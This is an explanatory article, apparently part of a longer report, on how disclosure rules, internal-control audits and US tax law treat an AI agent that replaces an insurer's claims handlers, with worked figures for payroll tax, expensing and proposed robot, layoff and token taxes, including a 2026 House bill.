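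A separate Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule, adopted in 2020, requires US public companies to describe their "human capital" where the information is material, including the number of people they employ and any measures that management focuses on. The insurer's headcount would fall from 120 to 70, and it would not count the AI agent because the agent is not a person it employs. If the company manages its business by claims per employee, it might have to discuss that measure, and a sudden jump would strongly suggest that the AI agent had taken over work from employees.

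Companies want better figures on their agent spending for their own use. The accounting firm EY was hiring a head of "agent economics" to oversee its AI workforce, according to Umesh (2026), in *EY to add “agent economics” role to scrutinise AI spending*. But the US rules don't require companies to publish what they spend on agents.

Plushcap's *If agents are building your app, who gets the W-2?* summarizes an argument by Vercel, a web hosting company, that companies should treat coding agents like salaried developers and capitalize their work on new software. (A W-2 is the form on which US employers report an employee's wages.) Existing rules already allow much of this, since Deloitte concludes that the same framework applies whether a person or an AI service does the development work. In one of Deloitte's examples, a company prepays $1 million for a million AI credits. In one month it uses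 200,000 credits to develop an approved project, 100,000 for maintenance and 50,000 for general research. It capitalizes $200,000, expenses $150,000 and keeps the other $650,000 as a prepayment.

Vercel's proposal would not affect the claims agent, because a human handler's wages are an expense too. It also would not create a separate figure for "digital labor," which would be hard to define because ordinary claims software also does work that clerks once did. A required figure for purchased services and software would be easier to produce, and it would show money moving away from wages without anyone having to decide which programs count as workers. The IASB is studying what investors need to know about intangible assets that companies do not record and the spending on them. In its 2026 slides, *Exploring user information needs*, the IASB asks national standard setters how the findings should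 affect the project, but it had not yet decided whether to change its plans.

### Who performs and approves a control

Suppose the agent approves a $4,000 claim and posts the accounting entry for the payment. A public company must have internal controls, which are procedures that prevent or catch errors in its accounts, and its management must assess every year whether they work. SEC rules define internal control over financial reporting as a process carried out by the company's board, management and other personnel. An AI agent does not belong to any of these groups, but it can perform a step in a control, as ordinary software has long done. Management is still responsible for the result, and the chief executive and chief financial officer must personally certify the company's reports.

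Auditors test software and people differently. A program that blocks every payment above $5,000 works the same way each time, so an auditor can test it once and rely on the result until someone changes the program. An employee's care can vary from day to day, so the auditor checks a sample of her decisions from across the year. An AI agent calls for both methods because it may treat two similar claims differently, as a person might, and its developer may replace the model overnight.

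The main guidance so far comes from COSO, a group of accounting and finance associations whose control framework most US public companies use. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026) applies the framework's 17 principles to eight types of AI use. Deloitte's *COSO Releases Publication on Internal Controls Related to Generative AI* lists processing transactions, carrying out tasks autonomously and monitoring among these uses, so the guidance covers AI that checks records as well as AI that prepares them. KPMG's *COSO releases GenAI roadmap* (2026) stresses that the guidance supports the framework but does not have its authority.

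EisnerAmper's *COSO Released GenAI Governance Guidance* (2026) recommends that companies treat an AI output as an assertion that still needs validation. On that view, the agent's entry is an assertion that the insurer owes the policyholder $4,000, and a separate control has to compare it with the policy and the evidence of the loss. A second agent could do some of that checking. But if both agents run on the same model, both may misread the same exclusion, so the second approval would not be an independent check.

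A human approval can also fail as a control. Under the standards of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which oversees auditors of public companies, a control is deficient if the person performing it lacks the authority or competence to do so effectively. The board's staff warned in 2013 that a sign-off alone is little or no evidence that a review worked. The insurer's ten remaining handlers would approve 24,000 claims a year, or 2,400 each, five times as many as a handler used to process. The insurer should record what each handler checked and how often they overruled the agent. It could also test the handlers by adding claims with known errors to the queue, since a handler who approves those is not performing a control, even if the log shows a sign-off.

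Regulators have not set detailed rules for any of this. In June 2026 Michal Dusza, a deputy chief accountant at the SEC, said prescriptive rules would be hard to write while the technology was changing so quickly, and pointed companies to COSO's framework and the SEC's existing guidance, according to Thomson Reuters' *SEC staff eye AI reminders, not prescriptive rules for financial reporting*. The PCAOB asked the public in 2026 how it should update auditing standards for AI in financial reporting, according to CalCPA, the California accountants' society. The Center for Audit Quality (2026), a group that represents audit firms, warns of "invisible AI" built into ordinary accounting software, which can affect a company's figures even if the company never decided to use an agent.

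When the developer hosts the agent, some of the controls are at the developer's offices, where the insurer's auditor can't easily test them. Companies that outsource payroll usually solve this problem with a SOC 1 report, in which an independent auditor examines the service provider's controls over a stated period. Before signing the contract, the insurer should ask the developer for a SOC 1 report and check that it covers changes to the model. If the report ends in September and the developer installs a new model in October, the insurer needs other evidence for the last three months of the year.

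## How present tax law treats the agent and the worker

Under federal income tax, the insurer can deduct both a claims handler's wages and the fees for the agent from its taxable profit in the year it pays them. Each dollar deducted saves 21 cents of tax at the 21% corporate rate. The clearest difference is payroll tax, which employers owe on wages but not on software fees. Economists disagree about how much that matters, and about whether the tax rules for equipment and software give machines a second advantage.

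### One dollar spent four ways

A business pays income tax on its profit, so it deducts its costs first. It deducts monthly wages and subscription fees in the year it incurs them, because it uses up what they buy almost at once. Equipment lasts longer, so under the traditional rule, called depreciation, the business deducts the price in installments over several years. Since 2002, Congress has repeatedly let businesses deduct some or all of the price in the first year. Tax lawyers call this bonus depreciation or, when it covers the whole price, expensing.

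The 2017 tax law let businesses immediately deduct the full cost of equipment and purchased software through 2022, then phased out that deduction. From 2022, it also made them spread their research costs, including software development, over five years. The 2025 tax law, known as the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, permanently restored immediate deductions for both kinds of cost, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Marginal Effective Tax Rates* (2025). Businesses must still spread the cost of research done abroad over 15 years.

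The table compares current law with the rules that would have applied in 2027 if Congress had not acted.

| One dollar spent on | Deducted in the first year without the 2025 law | Deducted in the first year now | Employer's payroll tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| A claims handler's wages | $1.00 | $1.00 | 7.65 cents |
| A subscription to an agent | $1.00 | $1.00 | None |
| Computer equipment | $0.20 | $1.00 | None |
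| US engineers' wages for developing software | $0.10 | $1.00 | Up to 7.65 cents |

The last row complicates the comparison between labor and machines, because software development spending is mostly engineers' pay. For three years, the law treated an engineer's salary less favorably than a claims handler's. The 2025 law therefore made it cheaper to employ the people who build agents, as well as to buy the computers that run them.

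The insurer gains little directly from the 2025 law, because it could already deduct a subscription. The immediate benefit goes to the developer and to the companies that fill data centers with chips. It reaches the insurer only if competition forces them to charge less.

The part of the $600,000 set-up cost that pays for writing code could qualify, but the treatment of configuring another company's hosted software is less settled. If the full $600,000 qualifies, the insurer saves $126,000 of tax in the first year instead of $42,000 in each of three years. The total saving is the same, but getting it sooner is worth about $6,000 at 5% interest.

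### The employer's payroll tax

US employers pay 6.2% of wages toward Social Security, up to an annual cap that a $60,000 salary does not reach, and 1.45% toward Medicare. The 50 handlers earn $3.0 million a year in total, so their employer pays 7.65% of that, or $229,500. The handlers pay the same amount out of their wages. No US law imposes an equivalent tax on the agent's fee. At the same rate, such a tax would raise $91,800.

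Employer-paid health insurance is exempt from payroll tax, so the handlers' benefits add little or nothing to the payroll tax bill. Federal unemployment tax is usually $42 per worker, or $2,100 for the 50 jobs. State unemployment taxes vary and usually rise for an employer whose former staff claim benefits, so the layoffs could increase the insurer's rate for the remaining workers.

With the 7.65% payroll tax included, the 50 handlers cost $3.83 million a year, compared with $1.4 million for the agent, including a third of its set-up cost. The insurer would save money by switching even without the tax. The tax would change which option is cheaper only if the agent cost between $3.60 million and $3.83 million a year. Whether the tax code causes much automation depends on how many businesses face such a small difference in cost.

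### Whether the tax code favors automation

The best-known estimate comes from *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?* (Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo, 2020), which measures the gap between what a business pays for labor or capital and what the worker or investor keeps.

The estimated effective tax on labor is 25.5% of compensation. This figure combines both halves of the payroll tax, 15.3%, with an average income tax of about 10% for people outside the top 5% of earners. It also includes an adjustment for employee benefits, which are untaxed but which workers value at only about 65 cents per dollar of cost. The estimate rises to 33.5% if it also counts the public benefits that people give up when they take a job.

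For capital, they estimated the share of an investment's return that goes to tax, accounting for how soon the business can deduct the purchase price. They averaged separate estimates for corporations and for businesses whose owners pay the tax personally, and for investments financed by debt and by equity. The effective rate on equipment and software was about 20% in 2000, 10% in the 2010s and 5% after the 2017 law. Faster deductions explained about half of the decline.

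The capital rate can fall far below 21% because of expensing, which lets a company deduct the full cost of an investment immediately. Suppose a company buys a $100 machine that brings in $110 a year later and is then worthless, a return of 10%. If the company deducts the $100 when the income arrives, it pays 21% of its $10 profit and earns 7.9% after tax. If it deducts the $100 immediately, it saves $21 in tax, so it has invested only $79 of its own money. A year later it pays 21% of the $110 and keeps $86.90, which is 10% more than $79. The government has in effect put up 21% of the money and taken 21% of the proceeds, so the tax does not reduce the company's rate of return. A company that borrows can also deduct its interest, which can push the effective rate below zero.

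Michel (2026), who directs tax policy studies at the libertarian Cato Institute, argues in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas* that expensing is not a subsidy because it only gives equipment the immediate deduction that wages have always had. Watson makes the same argument in *Increasing the Tax Burden on Capital Investment and Automation Hurts Workers*, written for the Tax Foundation, which generally favors lower taxes on investment. They describe the deductions correctly, since equipment, software and wages are all immediately deductible after the 2025 law.

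Michel also attributes the low capital tax rate largely to a failure to account for timing, since a business that deducts the whole price of an asset today has nothing left to deduct later. Eric Zwick, an economist who commented on the paper by Acemoglu and colleagues when it came out, had raised a narrower version of this concern. The paper estimated corporate tax rates from the taxes companies actually paid, which fall temporarily when companies take deductions earlier.

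But the tax rate is still low when the calculation properly accounts for timing. The Congressional Research Service compares taxes and deductions over an investment's whole life, discounting later amounts. For a corporation with a typical mix of borrowing and owners' money, it estimates the current rate at 3.3% for equipment and 1.8% for software. If the corporation borrows the full price, the rates are −21.2% for equipment and −23.3% for software.

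Michel's argument is stronger for very profitable investments. If a machine earns far more than the cost of the money invested in it, the government's 21% share of the extra profit is a real tax, and shareholders pay up to 23.8% on what they then receive. The combined top rate is about 40%, close to the top federal rate of 40.8% on wages. This combined rate is relevant to the taxation of a hugely successful AI developer, while the lower figures are more relevant to a business deciding whether to buy one more piece of software.

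Even so, comparing 25.5% with 5% exaggerates the effect on that decision, because the labor rate applies to the worker's whole compensation while the capital rate applies only to the return on the investment. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that software loses 23.4% of its value each year and that investors need a return of a little over 4%. On those figures, raising the tax rate on software from 5% to 25% would increase the yearly cost of using it by only about 4%. The employer's payroll tax adds 7.65% to cash wages, so it probably affects the choice more than the tax break for software.

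Acemoglu and colleagues also calculated the best tax rates, using a model in which each task goes to people or machines, whichever is cheaper. When the two cost nearly the same, automating a task displaces workers but barely raises productivity. The best rates in the model were 18.2% on labor and 26.7% on capital, and moving to them would raise employment by 4.0%. At those rates, a special tax on automation is unnecessary in the model.

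This result depends on how strongly savers respond to taxes. The model assumes that a 1% rise in the share of returns investors keep increases the supply of capital by 0.65%, and that workers respond about as strongly to keeping more of their pay. Zwick cited estimates between 6% and 14% for the same rise in investors' share. Robert Hall, another economist in the discussion, suggested that if the response were unlimited, the best tax rate on capital would be about 10%. Acemoglu answered that the evidence did not support an unlimited response, and Restrepo said that employment still rose when the model assumed a stronger response.

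Zwick also summarized some direct evidence on expensing. Firms that bought more equipment because of the faster deductions also paid more in total wages, and employment in the places most affected stayed level or rose. One study found that such firms hired more skilled workers and fewer unskilled ones. These results weaken the claim that expensing has so far destroyed jobs. They are less reassuring about AI agents, because much of the equipment needed operators, while an agent may take over the whole job.

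Acemoglu still holds this view. The Hamilton Project's *Building pro-worker AI* (2026), which he wrote with David Autor and Simon Johnson, asks Congress to bring the taxes on hiring and training workers closer to those on equipment and software. The income tax already treats staff training like software, since the Congressional Research Service puts the rate on both at 1.8%, but wages paid during training are still subject to payroll tax.

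### Who bears the payroll tax

Employers owe half of the payroll tax by law but may recover it by paying lower wages. Michel calls the employer's half the only significant asymmetry left in a firm's choice between labor and capital, and adds that economists generally assume workers bear most of it.

Suppose a handler's work is worth $64,590 a year to insurers. An insurer can pay a salary of $60,000 plus $4,590 for the employer's half of payroll tax. If Congress abolished the employer's half, each insurer would at first save $4,590 per handler. Insurers would then want more handlers and bid against each other until salaries approached $64,590. The handlers would end up with the money, and an hour of their work would cost an insurer as much as before.

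If wages adjust this way, the payroll tax in the long run lowers workers' take-home pay rather than raising the cost of labor, which may lead some of them to work less. Our insurer still saves the full $229,500 by cutting the jobs, but without the tax it would eventually have paid that amount in higher salaries.

Salaries take some years to adjust, however, because employers rarely cut pay when a tax goes up and don't immediately raise it when a tax goes down. Until salaries adjust, a change in the tax changes the cost of employing people, and this affects a business's choice between staff and an agent. Pay may never adjust for workers on the minimum wage, because an employer cannot lawfully pay them less to make up for the tax.

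AI agents could shift more of the payroll tax onto workers. If an agent can do a handler's job for $50,000 a year, an insurer focused on cost will pay no more than that for a handler, including payroll tax. The salary then has to fall to about $46,400. Handlers who refuse to work for that will lose their jobs partly because of the payroll tax, even though the employer bears none of it.

### Sales tax and VAT

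Sales taxes can work in the opposite direction, because they may apply to an agent's fee but never to an employee's wages. US states differ on whether they tax hosted software. California generally doesn't, but Texas generally treats it as data processing and charges its 6.25% state tax on 80% of the price, which would add $60,000 to the insurer's $1.2 million subscription.

In the EU, most businesses can reclaim the value-added tax (VAT) they pay on purchases, so VAT does not affect their choice between an agent and a worker. Insurers mostly cannot, because EU law exempts insurance from VAT and exempt businesses cannot reclaim the tax on their costs. A German insurer that paid €1.2 million for an agent would owe 19% VAT, or €228,000, that it could not recover. It would still save more than that in social insurance contributions, which cost German employers about a fifth of wages.

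When an AI agent buys things for its user, the company that operates the agent may have to collect the sales tax or VAT, because an AI system cannot owe tax. Under US state laws, this depends largely on whether the company handles the payment, according to Bloomberg Government's *Artificial Intelligence Goes Shopping, Creates Tax Challenges* (2026).

### The revenue at stake

While the 50 handlers are employed, they and the insurer together pay $459,000 a year in payroll tax. The handlers also pay about $300,000 in income tax, at an average rate of 10%. Replacing them with the agent cuts the insurer's yearly costs by $2.43 million. If the insurer keeps all of that as profit, it pays about $510,000 more in corporate income tax.

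The effect on the federal budget depends mostly on whether the handlers find similar jobs. If they all do, the government collects the extra $510,000 and loses nothing. If none of them does, it loses about $249,000 a year, not counting any benefits they claim. The developer's taxes may not make up the difference soon. According to *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they are not profitable, although their employees and suppliers do pay tax.

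The same change across the whole economy would affect the US government's main source of revenue. About three quarters of federal revenue comes from labor, according to *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026). Payroll taxes bring in 36% of the total and individual income taxes 49%, and about four fifths of the income tax falls on wages and retirement income.

Korinek and Lockwood expect this base to shrink because AI will reduce demand for human work in many occupations, shifting more of the economy's income to the owners of capital. Their technical paper, *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026), shows that as capital's share of income approaches 100%, the most a government can raise from labor taxes approaches zero as a share of output. They add that heavy displacement is not certain, since people may still want other people to provide some goods and services.

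A smaller shift of income from labor to capital would also affect tax revenue. Suppose labor receives 60% of national income and is taxed at 25%, while capital receives 40% and is taxed at 15%. The government collects 21% of national income. If the two shares swap, it collects 19%. It would still raise more dollars than before if AI made the economy at least 11% larger, but it might also have more unemployed people to support.

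Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, estimate AI's effect on federal debt, which the Congressional Budget Office expects to reach 175% of GDP in three decades. In their most disruptive scenario, AI adds one percentage point a year to productivity growth, and all the extra income goes to wealthy owners of capital. Debt is then 49 percentage points of GDP below the official projection. If high earners received the same extra income partly as wages, debt would be 94 points below it. The lighter tax on capital therefore removes almost half of the budget gain from faster growth.

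*Can AI restore fiscal sustainability in the US?* (Harris, Mehrotra and Overcash, 2026) finds a similar pattern over ten years. An exceptional rise in productivity could cut the annual deficit from about 6% of GDP to 2%, but the shift toward capital income and four other side effects of AI, such as longer lives and higher interest rates, could cancel more than half of the gain.

Whether labor's share of income is already falling depends on how it is measured. Acemoglu and colleagues report a drop from 63% to 56% between 1980 and 2017 in private businesses outside farming. Michel uses income in the whole economy after taxes and depreciation, and finds labor's share close to its long-run average of 69%. In *AI Is Not Going to Reduce Labor's Share of Income*, Long (2026) considers the worry about the tax base overstated and advises against changing taxes on the assumption that labor income will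 decline. The historical figures cannot settle whether it will, because few businesses had agents that could replace five in six of their claims handlers when those figures were collected.

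## Proposals to tax AI as if it were labor

When the insurer gives 50 handlers' work to the agent, it stops paying $229,500 a year in payroll tax. Some proposals would make it keep paying tax for the workers it no longer employs. Others would tax the sale or use of AI whether or not anyone lost a job. Of the 34 taxes Ramzanali lists, only four would charge employers for automating: a robot tax, a layoff tax, a surcharge for displaced workers, and equal taxes on labor and capital. Most of the recent tax bills in Congress target AI companies or data centers, whose sales and electricity use are much easier to measure than an agent's work.

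The table begins with the proposal that treats an AI agent most like a worker.

| Proposal | Who pays | What the government taxes | What is hard to measure | Cost to the insurer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imputed salary | Deployer | The salary a person would earn for the agent's work | A salary that nobody receives | $229,500 a year at the employer's payroll tax rate |
| Robot tax | Deployer | Use of automated systems in place of workers | Which systems count | Depends on the design |
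| Layoff tax | Employer | Jobs cut because of AI | Why the employer cut them | A single payment, depending on the rate |
| Payroll tax rate on AI | Deployer | The agent's fee | How much of a software bill is for AI | $91,800 a year |
| Token or revenue tax | Developer | The value of AI use or sales | Tokens, and sales between related companies | $36,000 a year at 3%, if the developer passes it on |

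### An imputed salary

Xavier Oberson, a tax law professor at the University of Geneva, proposed taxing businesses on the salary they would have paid a person to do a robot's work. Switzerland has long taxed homeowners similarly, on the rent their homes could have earned. Oberson also considered making robots themselves taxpayers one day, which would first require lawmakers to give them some form of legal personhood.

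The tax is easy to calculate in the first year, because the insurer knows what it paid its 50 handlers. By the fifth year, the calculation is mostly guesswork. The agent may be processing twice as many claims, and nobody can know whether the insurer would have hired another 50 people to do that or what they would have earned. A new insurer that used an agent from the start would have no former employees whose wages could be used to calculate the tax. It would gain an advantage over the older company unless the tax office taxed it on a hypothetical workforce.

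Faivre and Cen (2026), in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*, consider a payroll tax on AI the most natural way to replace lost payroll tax revenue, partly because the money funds retirement and health programs that displaced workers may need. But they see the same difficulty in measuring an AI worker's "pay" and also consider taxes on profits and on AI use.

### Robot taxes and layoff taxes

A robot tax charges an employer for using automated systems in place of workers. Bill Gates made the idea famous in 2017, when he suggested that a robot doing $50,000 worth of factory work should be taxed about as much as the person it replaced. In 2026 he called for taxes on both robots and AI tokens, according to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026).

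The main objection is that nobody has a workable definition of a robot. If the definition includes ordinary software, such as spreadsheets or an insurer's old claims program, the tax applies to nearly every business. If it covers only AI agents, a company can avoid the tax by automating the same job with fixed rules. Supporters can reply that tax law routinely draws arbitrary lines, but this one would also influence which technology businesses choose.

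*Position* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026), a paper in favor of token taxes, lists several other kinds of robot tax, including one that would deny businesses a deduction for spending on automation. If the insurer could not deduct the agent's $1.2 million fee, it would pay $252,000 more in income tax each year at the 21% rate, slightly more than the payroll tax it saves. An insurer that was losing money would pay no extra tax, however many people it had replaced.

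A layoff tax avoids the problem of defining a robot, because the government only has to count dismissals. State unemployment taxes, which usually rise after layoffs, already work a little like one. If the tax applied only to AI layoffs, the government would also have to establish that AI caused them. The insurer could attribute its layoffs to restructuring, or avoid layoffs by not replacing handlers who leave.

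Economists Falk and Tsoukalas, whose argument Faivre and Cen summarize, would tax automation because dismissed workers spend less and other businesses lose sales. An employer deciding whether to automate ignores that loss. But the same is true when an employer moves jobs abroad, so the argument better supports a tax on all large layoffs than one on AI. Under a general layoff tax, employers may hire fewer people because they would have to pay to dismiss them.

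Congress is also considering bills to collect the evidence an AI layoff tax would need. Osmonbekov reports that Representative Sara Jacobs co-introduced a bill that would require large employers and federal agencies to report AI-related layoffs, and that a bipartisan Senate bill would improve federal tracking of them.

### Equal taxes on labor and capital

Congress could also narrow the gap between taxes on people and taxes on machines without deciding which machines replace people. Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals* reports that the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy, a left-leaning research group, recommends changing depreciation rules to treat investments in AI and automation roughly neutrally relative to labor. The insurer rents its AI agent, so it would pay more only if slower deductions for data centers led the developer to raise its price.

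Payroll tax matters more to the insurer. If Congress taxed the agent's fee at the employer's rate of 7.65%, a dollar spent on the agent would bear the same tax as a dollar of wages, and the government would collect $91,800. Recovering the full $229,500 would require a rate of about 19%, because the agent costs so much less than the handlers did. If competition halved the fee, that rate would double to 38%.

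The higher rate protects government revenue, but it taxes spending on AI more heavily than spending on wages. It could also bring in more than the government lost. If the 50 handlers find similar jobs, the government will collect payroll tax from their new employers as well as the $229,500 tax on the agent.

Cutting payroll tax on people would treat human labor and AI equally without requiring a definition of AI, but Congress would have to replace a large amount of lost revenue.

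### Token and revenue taxes

Some proposals would tax AI by the token, a small unit of text or data that a model processes, often part of a word. AI companies already count tokens to bill their larger customers, so a token tax looks easy to collect. The investor Mark Cuban has proposed a charge per token, and Mallory McMorrow, a Michigan state senator who ran for the US Senate, included a "Token Tax" in a plan to protect workers. Tom Steyer, who ran for governor of California, proposed charging large AI companies "a fraction of a cent" per unit of data but did not say what fraction, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive*.

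A fixed charge per token would quickly become too high or too low. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) cites an estimate by the writer Dave Friedman that the price of a token has fallen roughly two-hundredfold a year. A tax of 50 cents per million tokens would be 5% of the price of a model that costs $10 per million. After a two-hundredfold fall, the model would cost 5 cents per million and the tax would be ten times the price.

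Friedman also objects that the taxpayer controls the measure. Each developer designs its own tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, and can redesign it to produce fewer of them. A tax on revenue avoids both problems. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* favors revenue as a base because it is closer to the value AI companies capture, but the paper's economic model does not include tokens and so cannot test how companies would manipulate token counts.

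Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii drafted a tax on AI companies' revenue, with higher rates on higher revenue, according to *AI Tax Coming?* (Kumaresan, 2026). Companies could not deduct the tax from their taxable profit, so $100 of it would cost a profitable company the full $100, instead of $79 if it were deductible.

Faivre and Cen also consider taxing unusually high profits from AI. A company such as Google would have to separate its AI profits from its other profits, either in its tax return or by moving its AI business into a subsidiary. The tax would also raise nothing from a developer that is still losing money, even if its customers were cutting jobs.

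### The August 2026 House bill

Representatives Greg Casar, Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs, all Democrats, introduced the AI Tax and Work Protection Act on August 6, 2026. It would tax companies that develop large AI models, modify them or sell access to them. PRIA's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary of the bill, explains that a company would owe the larger of two amounts:

- 2% of the fair market value of the tokens it processes;
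- 3% of what it charges for AI services, plus certain transactions with related companies.

The token calculation gives a higher tax than the revenue calculation when the tokens are worth more than one and a half times the revenue. Suppose a developer processes tokens worth $200 million but gives many of them away in a free chatbot and collects only $100 million. The tax is $4 million calculated on tokens and $3 million calculated on revenue, so the developer owes $4 million. Casar told the New York Times that taxing the higher of the two would stop companies from "rapidly changing the definition of a token", according to an extract in TaxProf Blog's *The AI Token Tax*. Three months earlier, in *Tax AI to Create Jobs*, Casar (2026) had suggested measuring computing power alongside tokens and charging a higher rate for AI that big corporations use.

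Both rates would rise with unemployment. The starting rates would apply while U-4 is at or below 5%. U-4 is an official measure that counts the unemployed plus people who have stopped looking for work because they think there is none. It is a crude basis for the tax, because an ordinary recession would raise the rates even if AI had nothing to do with it. If displaced handlers all took worse-paid jobs, unemployment, and therefore the tax, might not rise. The bill would give the Bureau of Labor Statistics $20 million a year to study effects such as lower pay and shorter hours, but the tax rates would not depend on the results.

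All the revenue would go to a new Work Protection Administration in the Department of Labor. The agency would give grants to states, local governments, schools and nonprofits to hire people for work such as child care and building houses. The jobs would have to be full-time and come with health insurance and at least 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave. A human would have to perform the main duties, so a grant could not pay for an AI agent.

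Under the bill, whether AI replaced workers matters only when a company runs an open-weight model. The company then pays the tax itself if it uses the model to reduce workforce costs, according to the Office of Rep. Greg Casar's *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026). An insurer that downloaded a free model to replace 50 claims handlers would owe tax, while one that used it to help its existing handlers probably would not. It is less clear whether an insurer that kept its handlers but stopped hiring would owe tax. Because nobody sells the tokens, the insurer or the tax office would have to estimate their value, perhaps from what a hosting company charges to run the same model.

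The *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026) went to the committees on Education and Workforce and on Ways and Means. Representative Ro Khanna joined as a sponsor two weeks later. Neither committee appears to have acted on the bill by early December, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Its sponsors can reintroduce it in the next Congress. Democrats won both houses in the November elections, and tax bills can pass the Senate by a simple majority through budget reconciliation, but President Trump could still veto such a bill.

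### What the bill would cost the insurer

At 3%, the tax on the agent's $1.2 million fee comes to $36,000 a year. If the developer passes on the full tax, the insurer pays $720 for each job it cut, compared with the $4,590 in payroll tax it used to pay for each handler. The insurer still saves about $2.4 million a year by using the agent. On cost alone, it would keep the handlers only if the tax exceeded 200% of the fee.

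The actual tax might be even smaller, because many companies that sell agents rent the underlying model from a larger developer. If the insurer's developer pays $300,000 of its $1.2 million to rent a model, and the tax applies only to that payment, the tax comes to $9,000.

Casar wants to create jobs as fast as AI eliminates them, but the $36,000 tax would not pay one handler's salary. Paying for 50 jobs at $60,000 each would take $3.0 million, two and a half times the agent's fee. The fund would also receive money from AI use that eliminates no jobs. Even so, at the starting rates the tax would raise modest revenue, and it would change an employer's decision only when an agent and the staff it would replace cost almost the same.

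Casar accepts that the tax may slow the adoption of AI, and calls this "a feature as much as a bug" because workers would have more time to adapt. Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon of the Brookings Institution, whose analysis Leddy summarizes, think a tax specifically on AI would slow adoption without raising enough money to matter much for the national debt. They would rather raise taxes on capital income in general.

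### Taxing consumers or businesses

Irwin and colleagues make the fullest case for a token tax. They would add a percentage to the price of tokens at the point of sale. The country where the customer uses the AI would collect the tax, even if the model ran in another country. Countries without large AI companies would therefore get a share of the revenue.

Irwin and colleagues propose checking the reported token counts in three stages. First, the cloud company that runs the model would compare the developer's count with its own records. If that failed, the government would assume an average count for that type of model, much as Norway has used standard prices to tax oil. As a last resort, auditors would inspect the model's inner workings. Irwin and colleagues rate token taxes as highly auditable, but they say the first two stages are unsolved technical problems. There is also a gap for companies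 that run models on their own computers, which Irwin and colleagues hope to close with an international registry of advanced chips.

A tax set as a percentage of the price may not need much of this, because invoices and payment records already show what customers paid, as they do for any sales tax. Token counts matter mainly where there is no ordinary sale, such as when a company uses its own model.

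The bigger problem is that Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumption, so a chatbot sold by one business to another would be exempt, as would the insurer's agent. They want to tax AI partly to remove employers' incentive to replace people, but their tax would apply to a person who asks a chatbot for recipes and not to a company that replaces 50 employees with AI.

They take the exemption from Korinek and Lockwood (2026), who have a consistent reason for it. A tax on business inputs can push companies toward a more expensive way of doing the same work. Suppose an agent can process a claim for $50 and a person for $52. A 10% tax raises the agent's price to $55, so the insurer uses the person and society spends $2 more than necessary. Taxes on inputs can also pile up, because each company in a chain pays tax on a price that already includes the previous company's tax. Korinek and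 Lockwood would tax AI services that consumers buy for themselves, and leave robots, computing power and business software untaxed for now. A general consumption tax would tax the insurer's policyholders at the same rate whether a person or an agent processed their claims.

Casar answers that revenue from an AI tax grows as companies use more AI, while corporate profits may be unrelated to AI use. That is a reason to want the revenue, but it does not justify the extra $2. A better reply is that payroll tax is also a tax on a business input. If a person's true cost is $50 and payroll tax adds $4, an insurer will choose an agent that costs $52, so the tax wastes $2 by favoring the agent. A similar tax on the agent would correct that. This reply is weaker in the long run if workers bear the payroll tax through lower pay, as most economists believe.

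Korinek and Lockwood discuss another exception, from work by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz. If it is costly to compensate people who lose out through taxes and benefits, a government may do better to tax technology that replaces workers, so that companies develop more technology that helps workers. The effect fades once human labor has lost most of its value. Korinek has an unpaid position on an economic advisory council at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, but he and Lockwood state that the company had no input into their analysis.

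Their advice also changes for a hypothetical economy in which AI systems reinvest most of what they produce and little reaches consumers. Governments would then have to tax the systems' capital directly. In a simple version of their model, the best yearly rate depends only on how patient people are. If they value consumption next year at 96% of consumption now, the rate is 4%.

### Higher prices and moving abroad

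Developers may pass a tax on to their customers through higher prices. Irwin and colleagues compare this with tariffs and worry that people on tight budgets could lose access to AI. They recommend exempting smaller AI companies and studying the effect before setting a rate. The sums are small for the insurer's policyholders. The $36,000 comes to $1.50 for each of the 24,000 claims, while the agent saves the insurer about $100 per claim. Faivre and Cen point out that higher prices can also serve the tax's purpose if it is meant to discourage some uses of AI.

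Developers may also move to countries with lower taxes. Irwin and colleagues acknowledge evidence that innovative companies do this, but a tax based on the customer's location gives them less reason to move. Such a tax would not stop the insurer from hiring a foreign outsourcing firm that uses its own agent. The insurer would then be paying for processed claims, so a tax on AI sales might not apply.

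Token taxes pose an additional problem for countries outside the United States, because most large AI companies are American. The United States threatened tariffs over European taxes on digital services, and Irwin and colleagues expect similar pressure against token taxes. They suggest that groups of countries act together.

Taxes on data centers are easier to administer but also easier to avoid by relocating. Representative Andrea Salinas has proposed charging larger data centers one cent per kilowatt-hour, which she expects to raise $1.76 billion a year. The tax can be calculated from an electricity meter, but meter readings don't indicate whether the computers replaced workers. Senator Mark Warner's *National Workforce Transition Fund Act* (2026) would also raise money from AI infrastructure, in this case to help displaced workers, and its text states a preference for this approach over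 taxing AI use. Leddy reports that the Tax Foundation expects some data centers to move overseas if Warner's plan ends their immediate deductions.

### What companies have offered and governments have enacted

Some AI executives support a tax on their own industry. Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei has suggested that the government tax revenue from model use at 3% and redistribute the money, and acknowledged that this was against his economic interest. Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, said his company was willing to pay a 10% tax on its token use. OpenAI's Sam Altman favors giving the public a stake in AI companies, which would pay out if the companies became very valuable but would not change the cost of replacing an employee with AI. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic answered when Osmonbekov asked whether they supported the proposed taxes.

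No government appears to have enacted a tax on imputed AI salaries, tokens or AI layoffs. South Korea reduced a tax credit for businesses that invested in automation, a change often called the first robot tax although it did not tax robots. Virginia has approved what Faivre and Cen believe is the first US tax linked directly to data centers' electricity use.

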